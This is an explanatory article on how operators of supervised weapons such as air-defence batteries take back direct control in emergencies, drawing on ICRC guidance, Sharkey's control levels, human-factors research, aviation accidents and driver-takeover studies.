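# Switching from supervisory to direct control of a weapon in an emergency

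## What does it mean to switch levels of control of a weapon?

Many weapons, especially air defences, can find, track and attack targets by themselves while a person watches and can step in. Engineers call this supervisory control. Under direct control, a person makes each decision or movement, on the spot or from a distance. A switch of control is any shift of decisions or actions between the person and the machine, from cancelling one shot to aiming and firing by hand. Crews make many of these changes without time pressure, for instance when the threat of attack falls. In an emergency, the supervisor has to make the change during an attack that the machine has already begun.

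Suppose an operator is supervising a surface-to-air missile battery in automatic mode. A mode is a setting that determines which steps the weapon takes without a person's approval. The software has labelled an approaching object as a hostile missile and will launch in a few seconds, but the object is flying more slowly than a missile should. It may be a friendly aircraft returning to base, or the speed reading may be wrong and a missile will hit the airfield behind the battery within a minute. The operator can cancel this launch, order the whole battery to hold fire, switch to a mode in which every shot needs approval, or run the engagement by hand. If the object is a missile, any of these choices could lead to deaths on the ground. To choose well, the operator must first work out what the software has determined and why.

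### Modes and levels of control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes three modes of human control in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). In direct control, a person constantly operates the system's functions, on site or remotely, so those functions are not autonomous. In shared control, the person operates some functions and supervises the machine as it runs others. In the usual example, an armed drone, the crew controls the targeting while the aircraft may fly and navigate by itself. In supervisory control, the machine performs the task autonomously while the person supervises, gives instructions and can take back control.

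These modes apply to individual functions, so one weapon can combine several of them. A battery may search the sky automatically while its crew controls every launch. The functions that matter most here are selecting a target and attacking it, which the ICRC calls critical functions.

Military writers more often describe control in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack without their approval, on the loop if it will attack unless they step in, and out of the loop if it selects and attacks targets with no human involvement. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use "out of the loop" to describe a supervisor who has lost track of the system and its surroundings because the machine was doing the work. An operator with a working cancel button is on the loop in the military sense but may still be out of the loop in this second sense.

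The roboticist Noel Sharkey offers a finer scale in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a short guide for diplomats. He graded each level by whether it lets a person judge if an attack is lawful. Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on such weapons.

| Level | Who does what | Example | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
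| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The crew of a remotely flown drone finds and chooses its own target | The ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Targeting software gives headquarters staff a ranked list | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | A sentry gun detects an intruder and waits for permission to fire | Unacceptable |
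| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | A missile battery runs in automatic mode | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | A loitering munition hunts for radars | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's objection to level 3 is surprising, since the weapon doesn't attack until a person agrees. The objection is based on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests and neglect evidence against it, and would apply even if the operator had unlimited time. Level 4 adds a deadline, and the weapon fires unless the operator stops it in time. Hesitating at level 3 would instead let a possible attacker through. The period in which a person can still stop a level 4 attack is the veto window, and most of the argument about emergency takeover concerns what a person can do in that time.

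### Where existing weapons sit

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is still the fullest public inventory. The ICRC counted 154 systems in it with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention, and another 50 recognised targets automatically but only to advise an operator. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the weapons able to engage by themselves were mostly defensive and worked under human supervision. Armed forces intended them to fire autonomously only when a person would not have time to respond.

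Patriot, the American long-range air-defence missile system, can switch between a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator approves each launch (level 3), and an automatic mode, in which it launches unless an operator intervenes (level 4). Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending warships, has a similar range of settings, up to one in which the ship fires at anything that matches criteria the commander has approved in advance. Close-in guns such as Phalanx shoot at missiles in the last kilometre or two before impact. An operator can in principle stop them, which makes them level 4, but has only the few seconds a fast missile takes to cover that distance. Active protection systems, which shield tanks from rockets and missiles, must fire within a fraction of a second, so the only human decision is whether to switch them on, which in practice makes them level 5.

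Sentry guns were at level 3 when the ICRC surveyed them. They picked out people on their own but needed a person's authorisation to fire, although manufacturers had also offered versions that could fire without it. Loitering munitions, a cross between a missile and a drone, were the only offensive exception in the 2017 inventory. Some circle over an area until they detect a radar of a known type, then dive on it. People choose the area, the duration and the category of target beforehand, but not the particular radar.

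A weapon's level of control describes what its operator is permitted to do. The operators of two weapons may both have a veto, even if only one of them has enough time to use it.

The ICRC's 2019 survey found no autonomous weapon in use that directly attacked people without human authorisation, but that finding no longer holds. In November 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) described a case from about two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. The evidence that software chose the targets is a statement by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who has a commercial interest in the claim.

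Investigators have examined a later case more closely, in which a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, Ukrainian specialists found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of such drones but no antennas, and the group of about six drones had sent no radio signals. Operators had apparently programmed a route to a gas station and let the drone choose its final target. Its software looked for propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. These findings come from one side in the war, though the missing antennas are physical evidence. The drone was targeting an object and killed the people close to it, so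 this was not a case of a machine choosing to attack people.

Both armies are testing drones that choose targets independently. Meduza reports that up to the summer of 2026 they had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen. International rules lag behind this technology, and a review conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, which the ICRC (2026) regretted. Operators cannot take direct control of a drone that has no link to them, so they can change their minds only before launch. Switching in an emergency is therefore a problem only for weapons that keep a person connected, which still include nearly all large air defences.

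### Four kinds of switch

Before stepping in, a supervisor needs situation awareness. The American engineer Mica Endsley set out the best-known form of its standard definition in 1995, with three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant things in the surroundings, comprehension is understanding what they mean for the task, and projection is foreseeing what they will do next. The supervisor needs this awareness of the machine as well as its surroundings. In the example of the missile battery, the operator perceives that the object is slow, comprehends that it may be a friendly aircraft on which the battery is about to fire, and projects where the aircraft and interceptor will be in ten seconds.

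Four different actions count as taking back control, and they draw on this knowledge unequally.

Vetoing one shot requires the least knowledge. The operator needs only a good reason to doubt the machine's label for one object, and can leave the rest of the battle to the machine. That knowledge must be exact, though, because vetoing the wrong track cancels a sound attack and lets the mistaken one continue.

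An operator who suspects that something is wrong can suspend all fire without knowing which track is in error. The risk is that the battery cannot protect anyone from other threats in the air while it holds fire. The ICRC uses civilian examples to show that interrupting an autonomous system immediately can be more dangerous than waiting. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a self-driving car that stops on a busy highway creates a new hazard.

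An operator who changes a weapon's mode has to know which mode is active, which steps the new mode returns to the crew, and what happens to engagements already under way. An operator who switches a battery from automatic to semi-automatic firing without realising that launches now need approval has accidentally stopped it from firing.

An operator who takes manual control needs all three of Endsley's levels of situation awareness at once. The operator must know which objects are hostile, which of them the battery has already engaged, how many interceptors remain and what will arrive next. The operator must then control the weapon using skills that they may not have practised much recently. The ICRC compares this to aviation, where a change from autopilot to manual flight can be catastrophic if the pilot lacks an up-to-date understanding of the situation.

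The length of a takeover therefore varies with the task, and the time people need to press a stop button is a poor guide to the time they need to take over running an air battle.

### Four kinds of emergency

A weapon can work as designed and still wrongly identify a friendly or civilian aircraft as hostile. Air forces guard against this with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which aircraft answer a radio query to show that they are friendly, but a transponder may be faulty or silent. A veto is enough to prevent the harm, but the operator needs evidence other than the machine's own label to know when to use it.

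In a malfunction, part of the system fails. For example, a radar shows an object that does not exist, or a gun keeps firing. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A malfunction is a lapse in reliability, but even a perfectly reliable weapon can misidentify an aircraft every time the same unusual circumstances recur. A malfunction may also affect the display the operator needs to diagnose it, so suspending all fire is often the natural response.

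An unforeseen threat is one the designers did not plan for, such as drones too slow to match any target profile. Faced with such a threat, the weapon does nothing or wastes its missiles on decoys. Stopping it only helps the attacker, so a person has to take over and fight, which is the most demanding of the four switches.

Losing communications can remove the option to switch control. Intervening requires a working link or physical controls, so once the link to a remote weapon fails, its behaviour depends on instructions and fail-safes that people set earlier. A crew beside its launcher can still use its controls, but may lose the wider air picture that headquarters and neighbouring units supply.

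These emergencies can look alike at first. The slow "missile" on the operator's screen could be a misidentified aircraft, a radar fault or a new type of drone. The operator should veto an attack on an aircraft but may need to fire on a drone, so they have to diagnose the problem before acting, which takes time.

### The claim and where it comes from

Critics of supervised weapons draw these points together into a chain:

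1. The supervisor is detached from the task, because the machine is doing it.
2. Assessing the situation therefore takes time once a person is needed.
3. The fight does not allow that time.
4. The person decides in a hurry.
5. Errors follow.

Each link is an empirical claim that could fail independently of the others. A busy, well-informed crew may not be detached. A simple veto may need little assessment. A distant aircraft may leave minutes to decide. Experts sometimes decide quickly and well. An error may also come from the machine's data, in which case a person with more time would have made it too. The third link is the best supported by how armies use these weapons, if Boulanin and Verbruggen are right that autonomous fire is for engagements too short for a human response. But this also weakens the critics' case, because the alternative to a machine's shot in those engagements is often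 no shot at all, since a person would have no time for calm judgement.

The idea of supervisory control came from research in the 1960s on delayed signals. The engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleague William Ferrell, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how people could operate a distant mechanical arm, for instance on the moon, when every signal arrived late. Under direct control, the operator had to move the arm a little and wait. Sheridan and Ferrell proposed sending the machine goals and letting it handle the movements itself. Sheridan's 1992 book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* describes the supervisor's work as planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Sheridan also developed, at first with William Verplank, a ten-step scale of automation. In its later form, one step gives the human a limited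 time to veto before the computer acts, and Sharkey's level 4 applies that step to weapons.

The setting had since changed from the surface of the moon to air battle. The ICRC explains that supervisory control works best when the user can predict how the system will behave and so judge when to intervene, which requires a predictable environment. The surface of the moon is fairly predictable, but an air battle is hard to predict because the enemy is trying to be unpredictable and gives the operator no time to catch up.

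Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, applies the engineering idea to the debate on autonomous weapons. He proposes asking what level of supervisory control a person has over a weapon, instead of whether the weapon is autonomous, to make command more transparent and responsibility easier to assign. In the shorter *Guidelines* he adds a psychological argument, that a brief veto leaves "no room for doubt or deliberation". His example is the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war in 2003 (he gives the date as 2004), killing three airmen. Sharkey attributes the errors to the demands of a fast veto but does not reconstruct what the crews saw or which mode they were using, so the example is more an illustration of his argument than evidence for it.

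The ICRC has asked whether and when "safe takeover" is possible. It says an operator on the loop must have continuous situation awareness, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so. Even then, it warns, operators may trust the machine too much, may not know its state when they intervene, or may shift moral responsibility on to it. Takeover becomes unsafe when the machine works so fast that the operator has little time, or when there is a delay before the person regains control. For example, a driver may be unable to take back control of a self-driving car in time to brake. Unsafe takeover can also result in friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them.

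It concludes that nobody can assume a supervisor's intervention will work. This is more cautious than the critics' chain and rests on a somewhat different failure. An operator can avoid any hurried error and still reach the right decision a second too late to save the aircraft.

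## Why does a supervisor need time to understand the system before taking over?

An operator may need to press only one button to cancel a launch, but has a good deal of thinking to do first. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army's air defenders, describes this thinking with a scheme from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. A person picks out the important features of a situation, works out what state the system is in, identifies the problem, decides which task to do, plans how to do it and then acts.

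Practice lets people skip much of this sequence. In a familiar situation, they can go straight from the signs to the action by following a remembered rule, and well-drilled actions need no conscious thought. If no rule fits, the operator has to reason through the whole sequence, which is slow. Emergencies in automated weapons tend to require this slow reasoning, because designers have already automated many of the cases that a clear rule can settle.

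### The steps of a switch

To intervene in an emergency, a weapon's operator must complete seven steps: notice that something is wrong, find out which mode the system is in, read the state of the system and its targets, diagnose the problem, choose an action, carry it out, and wait for the system to respond.

Alarms help people notice only the faults that designers expected. If a missile battery misclassifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, it registers no fault, so the operator has to notice the odd speed reading unaided. Automation can also hide a problem by correcting for its effects. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985 (the paper gives the year as 1989). The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust, which kept the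 crew from noticing that the aircraft was close to going out of control. It fell thousands of feet before they recovered it.

The operator needs to know which mode the system is in because doing nothing prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode. Airline crews have also confused modes. Endsley lists a possible mode error in the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, where the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

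An operator takes longer to read the state of the battle if the screen shows only a hostile symbol, because they have to look elsewhere for the object's speed, height and IFF reply. This work grows with the number of objects. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment in which participants commanded missiles while answering messages. They could handle 16 missiles before their performance fell.

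Diagnosis is harder because several explanations can fit the same signs, as with the slow object, and the operator has to find evidence that distinguishes between them. Software may offer a diagnosis, which saves time if it is right. Chen and colleagues cite a simulator study in which about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid.

The choice of action depends on the diagnosis, what else is approaching, and how long each action takes. An operator who knows exactly what is wrong may still choose a remedy that leaves the airfield undefended, or may lose time asking a headquarters for permission.

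The operator can make mistakes in carrying out the choice, such as selecting the neighbouring track or pressing the right keys in the wrong order. The system then needs time to respond. An order to hold fire may not affect an interceptor that has already left its launcher, and the operator has to check whether the order worked before trying something else. This wait is a small version of the delay that Sheridan and Ferrell studied in remotely controlled mechanical arms.

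Operators do not always go through these steps in order. They may return to the display after a diagnosis fails, or suspend fire first and diagnose afterwards. An operator who has followed the suspicious object since it appeared has done much of the reading and some of the diagnosis before the emergency starts. The time needed to take over therefore depends heavily on how much the supervisor already knows.

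### Why the supervisor starts behind

Supervisors often miss information on their screens, partly because people are bad at watching for rare events. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Some designers ask operators to keep a log, but an operator can write down readings without considering what they mean. Reliable automation makes the problem worse by giving people good reason to relax. Kaber and Endsley add that someone monitoring a system may have less to do than a manual operator but more to watch. The US Army had to take vigilance seriously after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

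Even a supervisor who watches closely can fall behind. People remember and understand a situation better when they have had to decide what to do about it, which psychologists call the generation effect. Slides hosted by NASA use it to explain why pilots who have not been actively responding are slow to grasp what has gone wrong. Someone who only accepts or rejects a machine's choices has less need to work out how the parts of the situation relate.

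An experiment on weapon release, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), gives some support to this idea. Under partial automation, a computer located and identified the target, and the pilot released the weapon. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. This suggests that having to approve a shot may at least keep people more alert, though Sharkey considers approval an inadequate safeguard. Faster monitoring does not prove that they would refuse to fire at the wrong target.

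Automation also removes feedback. A person steering by hand feels the controls grow heavy or sluggish, but an autopilot masks these signs. Some displays show what the machine is doing but not why, or how close it is to its limits. Mumaw (2024) argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that the main job of human factors is to specify how an interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour. He uses aviation cases in which crews did not get this information, sometimes even though the automation worked as its designers intended. Hidden modes also deprive operators of feedback. Skraaning and Jamieson, who research control rooms, point out that these modes are typically a deliberate, if inadvisable, design choice, so testing the software for bugs would not remove them.

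Manual skill also fades, which affects the later steps of a switch. An operator who rarely runs an engagement by hand may have to consciously recall each control and procedure when the air picture already needs their full attention.

Finally, a supervisor with little to do usually takes on other work, such as radio calls or planning. An emergency forces them back to the task they had set aside. Psychologists call the pause before someone resumes an interrupted task the resumption lag. The supervisor has to remember what they were watching for and find out what has changed since, and a display that shows only the present makes this harder. If they last looked at the slow object a minute ago, they have missed its course since then, which may be the best clue to what it is.

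### Bainbridge's irony

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several of these problems together in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, but then rely on those same people to do the tasks designers could not work out how to automate and to take over when the machine fails. The operator's remaining work is therefore the hardest, and automation has removed the routine work that would have kept the operator in practice.

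Bainbridge argued that a supervisor may lack both long-term skill and knowledge of what the system is currently doing. An operator who was once experienced may no longer be after years of monitoring. She noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must take over at once has no such period, and has to act on minimal information until there is time to check, think and learn more about the plant.

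Hawley and colleagues make a similar argument about air defence. If designers automate whatever they can, the leftover tasks may not form a coherent job, and the operator cannot build a good mental model of the system from them. They think an operator without a sensible role in normal operation is unlikely to work well as a manual backup.

Air France flight 447 crashed on 1 June 2009 after control passed from the autopilot to pilots who did not understand what state the aircraft was in. According to the final report (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of the Airbus A330 as it cruised over the Atlantic at night. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was on a rest break, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

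The two co-pilots noticed within seconds that they had lost their speed readings. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The crew never identified the stall, even after the captain returned, and the aircraft hit the sea about four minutes and twenty seconds after the disconnection. All 228 people on board died.

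The feedback was misleading as well as sparse. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the data as invalid, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. A lack of time explains only part of this failure. The crew quickly noticed that something was wrong, and the speed readings soon recovered, but the crew did not reach the right diagnosis in the minutes that followed. An air-defence operator with a long veto window could also fail to diagnose a problem in the time available.

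### What happened in the laboratory

Accidents cannot show how often automation slows people down, because nobody investigates the handovers that go well. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment that became a standard reference on the question. Participants made decisions in a car-navigation task, with or without an expert system, a program that recommends choices by applying stored knowledge. At the first of five levels of automation, people decided alone. At the second, the system recommended a choice and the person decided. At the third, the system acted if the person consented, at the fourth it acted unless the person vetoed the choice, and at the fifth it acted with no human involvement. The top three levels closely resemble levels 3 to 5 in Sharkey's scale for weapons.

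The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had relied on automation decided more slowly, and slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. Automation had mainly reduced people's understanding of what the basic facts of the situation meant, though they could still report those facts. This loss was smaller for people who had kept more control over the decisions.

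Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Their results fit this explanation, because someone who had simply stopped watching should have missed the basic facts too. If they are right, telling an operator to pay closer attention will not be enough. A navigation choice is much simpler than an air battle, though, so the delay in their study cannot be used to predict the delay with weapons, even if the cause is the same.

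A later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber produced less clear results. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, under ten levels of automation from manual control to full automation. In some trials, control returned to them without warning three times, for a minute each. Help with carrying out actions improved normal performance the most, while sharing the work of devising a strategy with the computer reduced the number of targets people dealt with. The level of automation had almost no consistent relation to performance during the manual periods, and awareness tended to rise with more automation. The students may have learned to expect failures because they happened repeatedly, whereas a missile crew may face its first failure after months of reliable service.

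Individual experiments disagree, so a statistical summary is more useful. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in 2014 and defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over more stages of a task or needs less human input within a stage. They use "lumberjack effect" to mean that more automation improves normal performance but makes failures worse, as a taller tree falls harder.

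For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
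| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people felt it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages support the trade-off, but the evidence on failure and awareness is weaker than the evidence on routine work. Four of the eleven experiments on awareness found no effect and two found an improvement. The rankings also depended on which differences were statistically significant, so the numbers measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not how many seconds an operator loses.

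The harm seemed greatest when a machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, although it appears to rest on only two of them. For an air-defence crew, the boundary lies between software that labels and ranks tracks and software that also proposes or starts an engagement. This finding fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because people who still choose the action have to keep thinking about the situation.

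### The dissent from the control room

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reject the trade-off as a guide to complex workplaces, based on two decades of simulator studies of process control, many at the Halden project in Norway. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Those four gave little support to the trade-off. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, and military personnel managing simulated drones did worse at routine work when they had more automation. Only an experiment with airline pilots showed the expected routine benefit, and it did not test manual performance after a failure.

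Jamieson and Skraaning reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, while a computerised system guided them through procedures at four degrees of automation. In a scenario that Skraaning and Jamieson later described in more detail, the crew spent about 30 minutes testing a pressure relief system, and one valve stuck open. A plant disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the same fault back. Each time, the crew would ideally have closed a separate blocking valve quickly. Many found this difficult, and some never worked it out.

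The crews' measured situation awareness improved with more automation, whereas the lumberjack model predicts that it should decline. The degree of automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in awareness scores. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

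Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested their claim. The valve had failed, but the automated procedure system had kept working, and one would expect a working aid to help people manage a fault. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during a failure. They doubted the awareness measure, which asked operators afterwards how important various plant readings had been, because an operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real effect. The operators had also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

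Skraaning and Jamieson's answer to the point about numbers was fairly strong. They added data from two more scenarios, which gave them a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. Their defence of the awareness measure was weaker. They showed that an earlier method based on eye movements agreed with an established test, but this does not validate the questionnaire that replaced that method. They suggested that the operators may have complained because they were unfamiliar with the new system or disliked automation, which may be right but is hard to check.

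The objection about what failed matters most for weapons. When a battery labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, the automation is wrong, and the crew has to doubt the system that has been organising their work. The nuclear crews did not face that situation, so their results are more relevant to a jammed launcher or a broken radar, where reliable software could help a crew find the fault.

The dissenters still have a good case against applying results from experiments on students directly to trained crews. Skraaning and Jamieson quote a psychologist who criticises his own experiments for presenting failures at random, which prevents participants from learning when to expect one. In aviation and defence, he had seen a system's reliability depend on the context, so experienced people could predict when they would need to step in. A crew that knows its software confuses slow missiles with aircraft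 may begin checking before any alarm sounds, but it would not have this advantage if the failure were new to it.

### Software that cannot explain its answer

Machine learning may make this kind of expertise less useful. If a conventional program labels an object as a missile because its speed and height fall within set limits, an operator who knows the limits can see which reading to question. A neural network learns to classify objects from examples, and its label may not correspond to any rule the operator could check. The operator then has to diagnose the problem from independent evidence, such as an IFF reply or a report from another radar, which takes time to collect.

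Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI systems meant to support decisions often automate the analysis by accident. The decision-maker may then become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. This argument resembles Endsley and Kiris's account of passive processing, but it concerns engagement, and the paper does not measure how long diagnosis takes.

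Opaque outputs could plausibly slow diagnosis when an operator tries to check them. They could also speed it up, because an operator with no practical way to question a label may simply accept it. A fast response would then be a poor sign of understanding, and researchers who recorded only reaction times could mistake a crew that had given up checking for a well-informed one.

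## How long does taking over take, and how long is there?

An operator who steps in succeeds only if the intervention takes effect in time. This gives a simple condition:

noticing + assessing + deciding + acting + system response ≤ time available

Assessing includes finding out the mode, reading the state of the battle and diagnosing the problem. The first four terms add up to the takeover time, which runs from the first signal that a person is needed to that person's first effective action. The time available starts at the same signal and ends when intervening can no longer change the outcome. Both periods start whether or not the operator notices the signal, so if it sets off no alarm, most of the available time can pass before anyone sees it.

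The deadline depends on what the operator is trying to do. To stop a shot, the operator has to act before the launch, unless the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight. To fire at a target the software has ignored, the operator has to act while an interceptor can still reach it.

### An illustrative case

Suppose a missile is flying 5 metres above the sea towards a warship. The numbers here are illustrative. The ship's radar antenna is 20 metres up, and the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 27.6 kilometres away. (This distance in kilometres is approximately 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres.) The crew has to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. Their interceptor averages 900 metres per second, so it needs about 5.6 seconds to travel 5 kilometres.

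At 300 metres per second, the missile takes about 75 seconds to come within 5 kilometres, and the interceptor has to launch within about 70 seconds of the missile appearing. At 900 metres per second, the missile takes 25 seconds, and the interceptor has to launch within about 20. The radar has to detect the missile several times before the software can form a track, a continuous record of the missile's position and course. If that takes ten seconds, the operator has about 60 seconds to deal with the slower missile and about 10 to deal with the faster one.

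| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile comes within 5 km | 75 s after appearing | 25 s after appearing |
| Last useful launch | 70 s after appearing | 20 s after appearing |
| Operator's time once there is a track | 60 s | 10 s |
| Operator's time if the ship is to have a second shot | 52 s | None |

The last row assumes that the first interceptor misses and the ship immediately launches another. To leave time for a second shot at the faster missile, the ship would have to launch the first interceptor about 8 seconds after the missile appeared, before it had a track.

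Tripling the missile's speed cuts the operator's time to a sixth, because forming a track still takes the same amount of time. Other fixed delays also use up a larger share of the time when the missile is faster. If the launcher takes two seconds to respond to an order, the operator loses a thirtieth of the 60 seconds available at the lower speed, but a fifth of the 10 seconds available at the higher speed.

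In automatic mode, these periods are also the longest possible veto windows. Software that launches as soon as it has a track leaves the operator no time to veto, so designers have to make it wait. Against the slower missile, it could wait up to 52 seconds and still have time for a second shot. It could wait at most ten seconds against the faster one, and the ship would have to rely on a single interceptor.

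High-flying targets usually leave more time. An airliner at 10,000 metres would rise above the same antenna's horizon more than 400 kilometres from the ship, about half an hour's flight, although the radar might not detect it that far away. But the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute.

### Why averages mislead

Operators differ, and the same operator is faster on some days than others. Suppose that their assessment times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Most times are then fairly short, but a few are much longer. If the median is 6 seconds and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.5, the share of operators who finish assessing within t seconds is

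Φ((ln t − ln 6) / 0.5)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. About 36 per cent of operators would finish within 5 seconds and 85 per cent within 10.

The mean of this distribution is 6.8 seconds, but 15 per cent of operators would still be assessing the situation when a 10-second window closed. The window would have to last nearly 14 seconds for 95 per cent of them to finish, and about 19 seconds for 99 per cent, not counting the time to decide and act. One proposal for a guaranteed minimum sets it at five seconds, which would be too short for most of these operators.

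These numbers are invented, but real drivers' times have a similar spread. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found that means were about 12 per cent higher than medians in 14 studies that reported both. In a lognormal distribution, that gap implies a log standard deviation of about 0.48. The published means leave out drivers who never reacted, so they understate how long people take.

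*Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) reports that early studies recommended giving drivers of self-driving cars 3 to 5 seconds to take over, based on the mean times of expert drivers who were only waiting to do so. A driver who is tired, distracted or elderly may need longer.

### How quickly drivers take over

Most of the evidence on takeover times comes from cars that drive themselves but signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. They defined takeover time as the time from this signal or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Average takeover times for the 520 groups or conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

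They also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which shows what speeds people up or slows them down.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
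| Car asked the driver to take over | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration rather than by visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice is better supported. Since 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people under more than one condition, this effect suggests that the overall mean is too low for a first emergency.

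Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to intervene quickly from their motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking the wheel. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, which is a poor measure of how fast they could have been.

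Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure. They asked 26 drivers to read a newspaper or monitor the system until it prompted them to resume control. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and those reading a newspaper were slower and varied more. The slowest driver might have been much faster in an emergency, but Eriksson and Stanton still make a good case that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers.

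Takeovers have been faster in real cars than in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds. These were presumably test drivers whose job was to watch the road and step in. If so, they are more like an alert missile crew than someone reading a newspaper is, but they also had much less to catch up on.

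### From the first action to understanding

A driver can turn the wheel or brake before understanding the traffic. In one simulator study, drivers took on average half a second to look away from their other task, 1.5 seconds to put their hands on the wheel and about 3 seconds to check a mirror. Liang and colleagues report that the time people take to get their hands and feet ready changes little between situations. This suggests that most of the variation in takeover time comes from the thinking a situation requires.

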